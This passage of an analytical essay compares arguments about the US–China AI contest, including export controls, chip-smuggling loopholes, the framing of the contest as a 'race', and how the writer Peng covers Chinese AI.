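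McGuire argued in April that the US lead is holding and that export controls are a large part of the reason. He calls V4 uncompetitive with frontier US models and puts the lead at roughly seven months. DeepSeek admitted that it had too few chips to offer V4-Pro to most customers. McGuire argues that if Washington closed the loopholes in its controls on chips, models and chipmaking tools, the lead would grow to years.

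The chip shortage is his best evidence, because it connects the controls directly to something DeepSeek couldn't do. The seven-month lead is weaker evidence, because American labs were ahead before the controls began in October 2022 and nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. McGuire also suggested that the gap might be widening, but K3 made that look less likely.

The loopholes, at least, turned out to be large. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Chinese companies could also legally rent computing power in data centers abroad. On November 16, the Commerce Department began to close that route by requiring licenses for data centers in Malaysia and four other countries (Parekh 2026, *AI*). A week later, Scissors and Wong (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is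 an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting such loopholes. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, Rhodium Group expects US policy to settle between strict enforcement and deal-making with Beijing.

If that many chips got through, the lag that McGuire cites is the result of leaky controls. Stricter controls might slow Chinese labs further, but they might also speed up the Chinese chip industry. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that the controls push Chinese companies toward local suppliers and so help to create the rival that Washington fears. The controls aren't the only cause, because Beijing also set up a $47 billion chip fund in 2024 and has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products. Investors expect the local suppliers to do well. Peng's September digest reports that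 shares in the chipmaker Enflame rose 188% on their first day of trading in Shanghai, and links investors' appetite to Beijing's push for self-sufficiency.

The Brookings scholars Kyle Chan and Edelman object to the word "race." On the June podcast, Chan says it "flattens everything." In his account, US labs are racing one another toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any mental task a person can, while China wants to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. He calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled." Edelman thinks a race is a real political and economic imperative in China, but that officials in Washington more often use the idea to justify policies they already wanted.

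The US policy debate illustrates Edelman's point. The administration uses the race to argue for lighter regulation of AI companies, while Scissors and Wong use it to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that export controls damage American leadership.

Chan's contrast fits the Chinese government better than it fits some Chinese labs. His claim that AGI is not the goal, made in his testimony at the April hearing (Chan, 2026), is about policymakers. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek does care about AGI, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, based on leaked minutes of an investor meeting, discusses how he thinks it can be reached. It is also unclear whether China chose its strategy freely. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, leaves open whether the country prefers open models and rapid deployment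 or adopted them because it lacks chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the strategy to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities.

Chan and McGuire agree more than their slogans suggest. Chan told the podcast that export controls are limiting Chinese labs' computing power and slowing them down, at least in the near term. They differ mainly over how much the frontier matters. McGuire thinks extending a lead there is worth considerable sacrifice. Edelman is more interested in which country spreads AI through its economy first, and a lag of several months at the frontier could make little difference to that.

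Chinese scientists disagree about the contest too. On March 29, 2025, Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, told an audience in Beijing that Chinese AI was exciting on the surface and chaotic in substance. According to the China Media Project's detailed account of the speech, Zhu said that journalists exaggerated the country's progress and that the public then pressured officials to base policy on those stories. He called China's most celebrated AI startups overvalued and, so far, unprofitable. He said that China's own limited understanding, rather than foreign technology restrictions, was what really held it back, and that if it only repeated the American path, "we will always be followers."

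Zhu still believes there is a race. His January 2025 essay, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, describes a contest over narrative as well as technology, in which money flows to the United States and widens its lead. His complaint in March was that China had chosen the wrong way to compete.

Peng published his post on the speech two days after Zhu gave it. Several market-oriented Chinese outlets covered the warning, but Xinhua and the People's Daily left it out. On April 15, a Peking University institute issued a "clarification" on Zhu's behalf, saying that some media had misrepresented remarks from a closed-door meeting. Peng's title closely matches the China Media Project's translation of Zhu's words, so there is no sign that he made them stronger.

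Peng takes no explicit position on whether the United States and China are in an AI race. He doesn't address the question in the titles and subtitles of his posts from the first half of 2025, in his essay on V4 or in the lead stories of the two 2026 digests. He also doesn't say there whether Washington should keep its export controls. The digests report American alarm without endorsing it.

Peng does use the language of competition, but mostly for companies. In June 2025, he called AI a battle that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, must not lose. The October digest refers to an "agent race" and a "frontier AI chip race," both between companies. In his V4 essay, the rivals he expected to keep DeepSeek from repeating its 2025 shock were all Chinese. His subject matter is therefore close to Chan's, with its attention to products, prices and who is using what.

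Peng's way of measuring the gap is closer to McGuire's. When he writes that Chinese labs are closing the gap with o1, or are within three months of the top US models, he assumes a single frontier with American companies on it, though he puts the Chinese labs much nearer to it than McGuire does. His posts on Huawei's Pangu and on DeepSeek's trouble with R2 contain material for both sides of the argument about chips.
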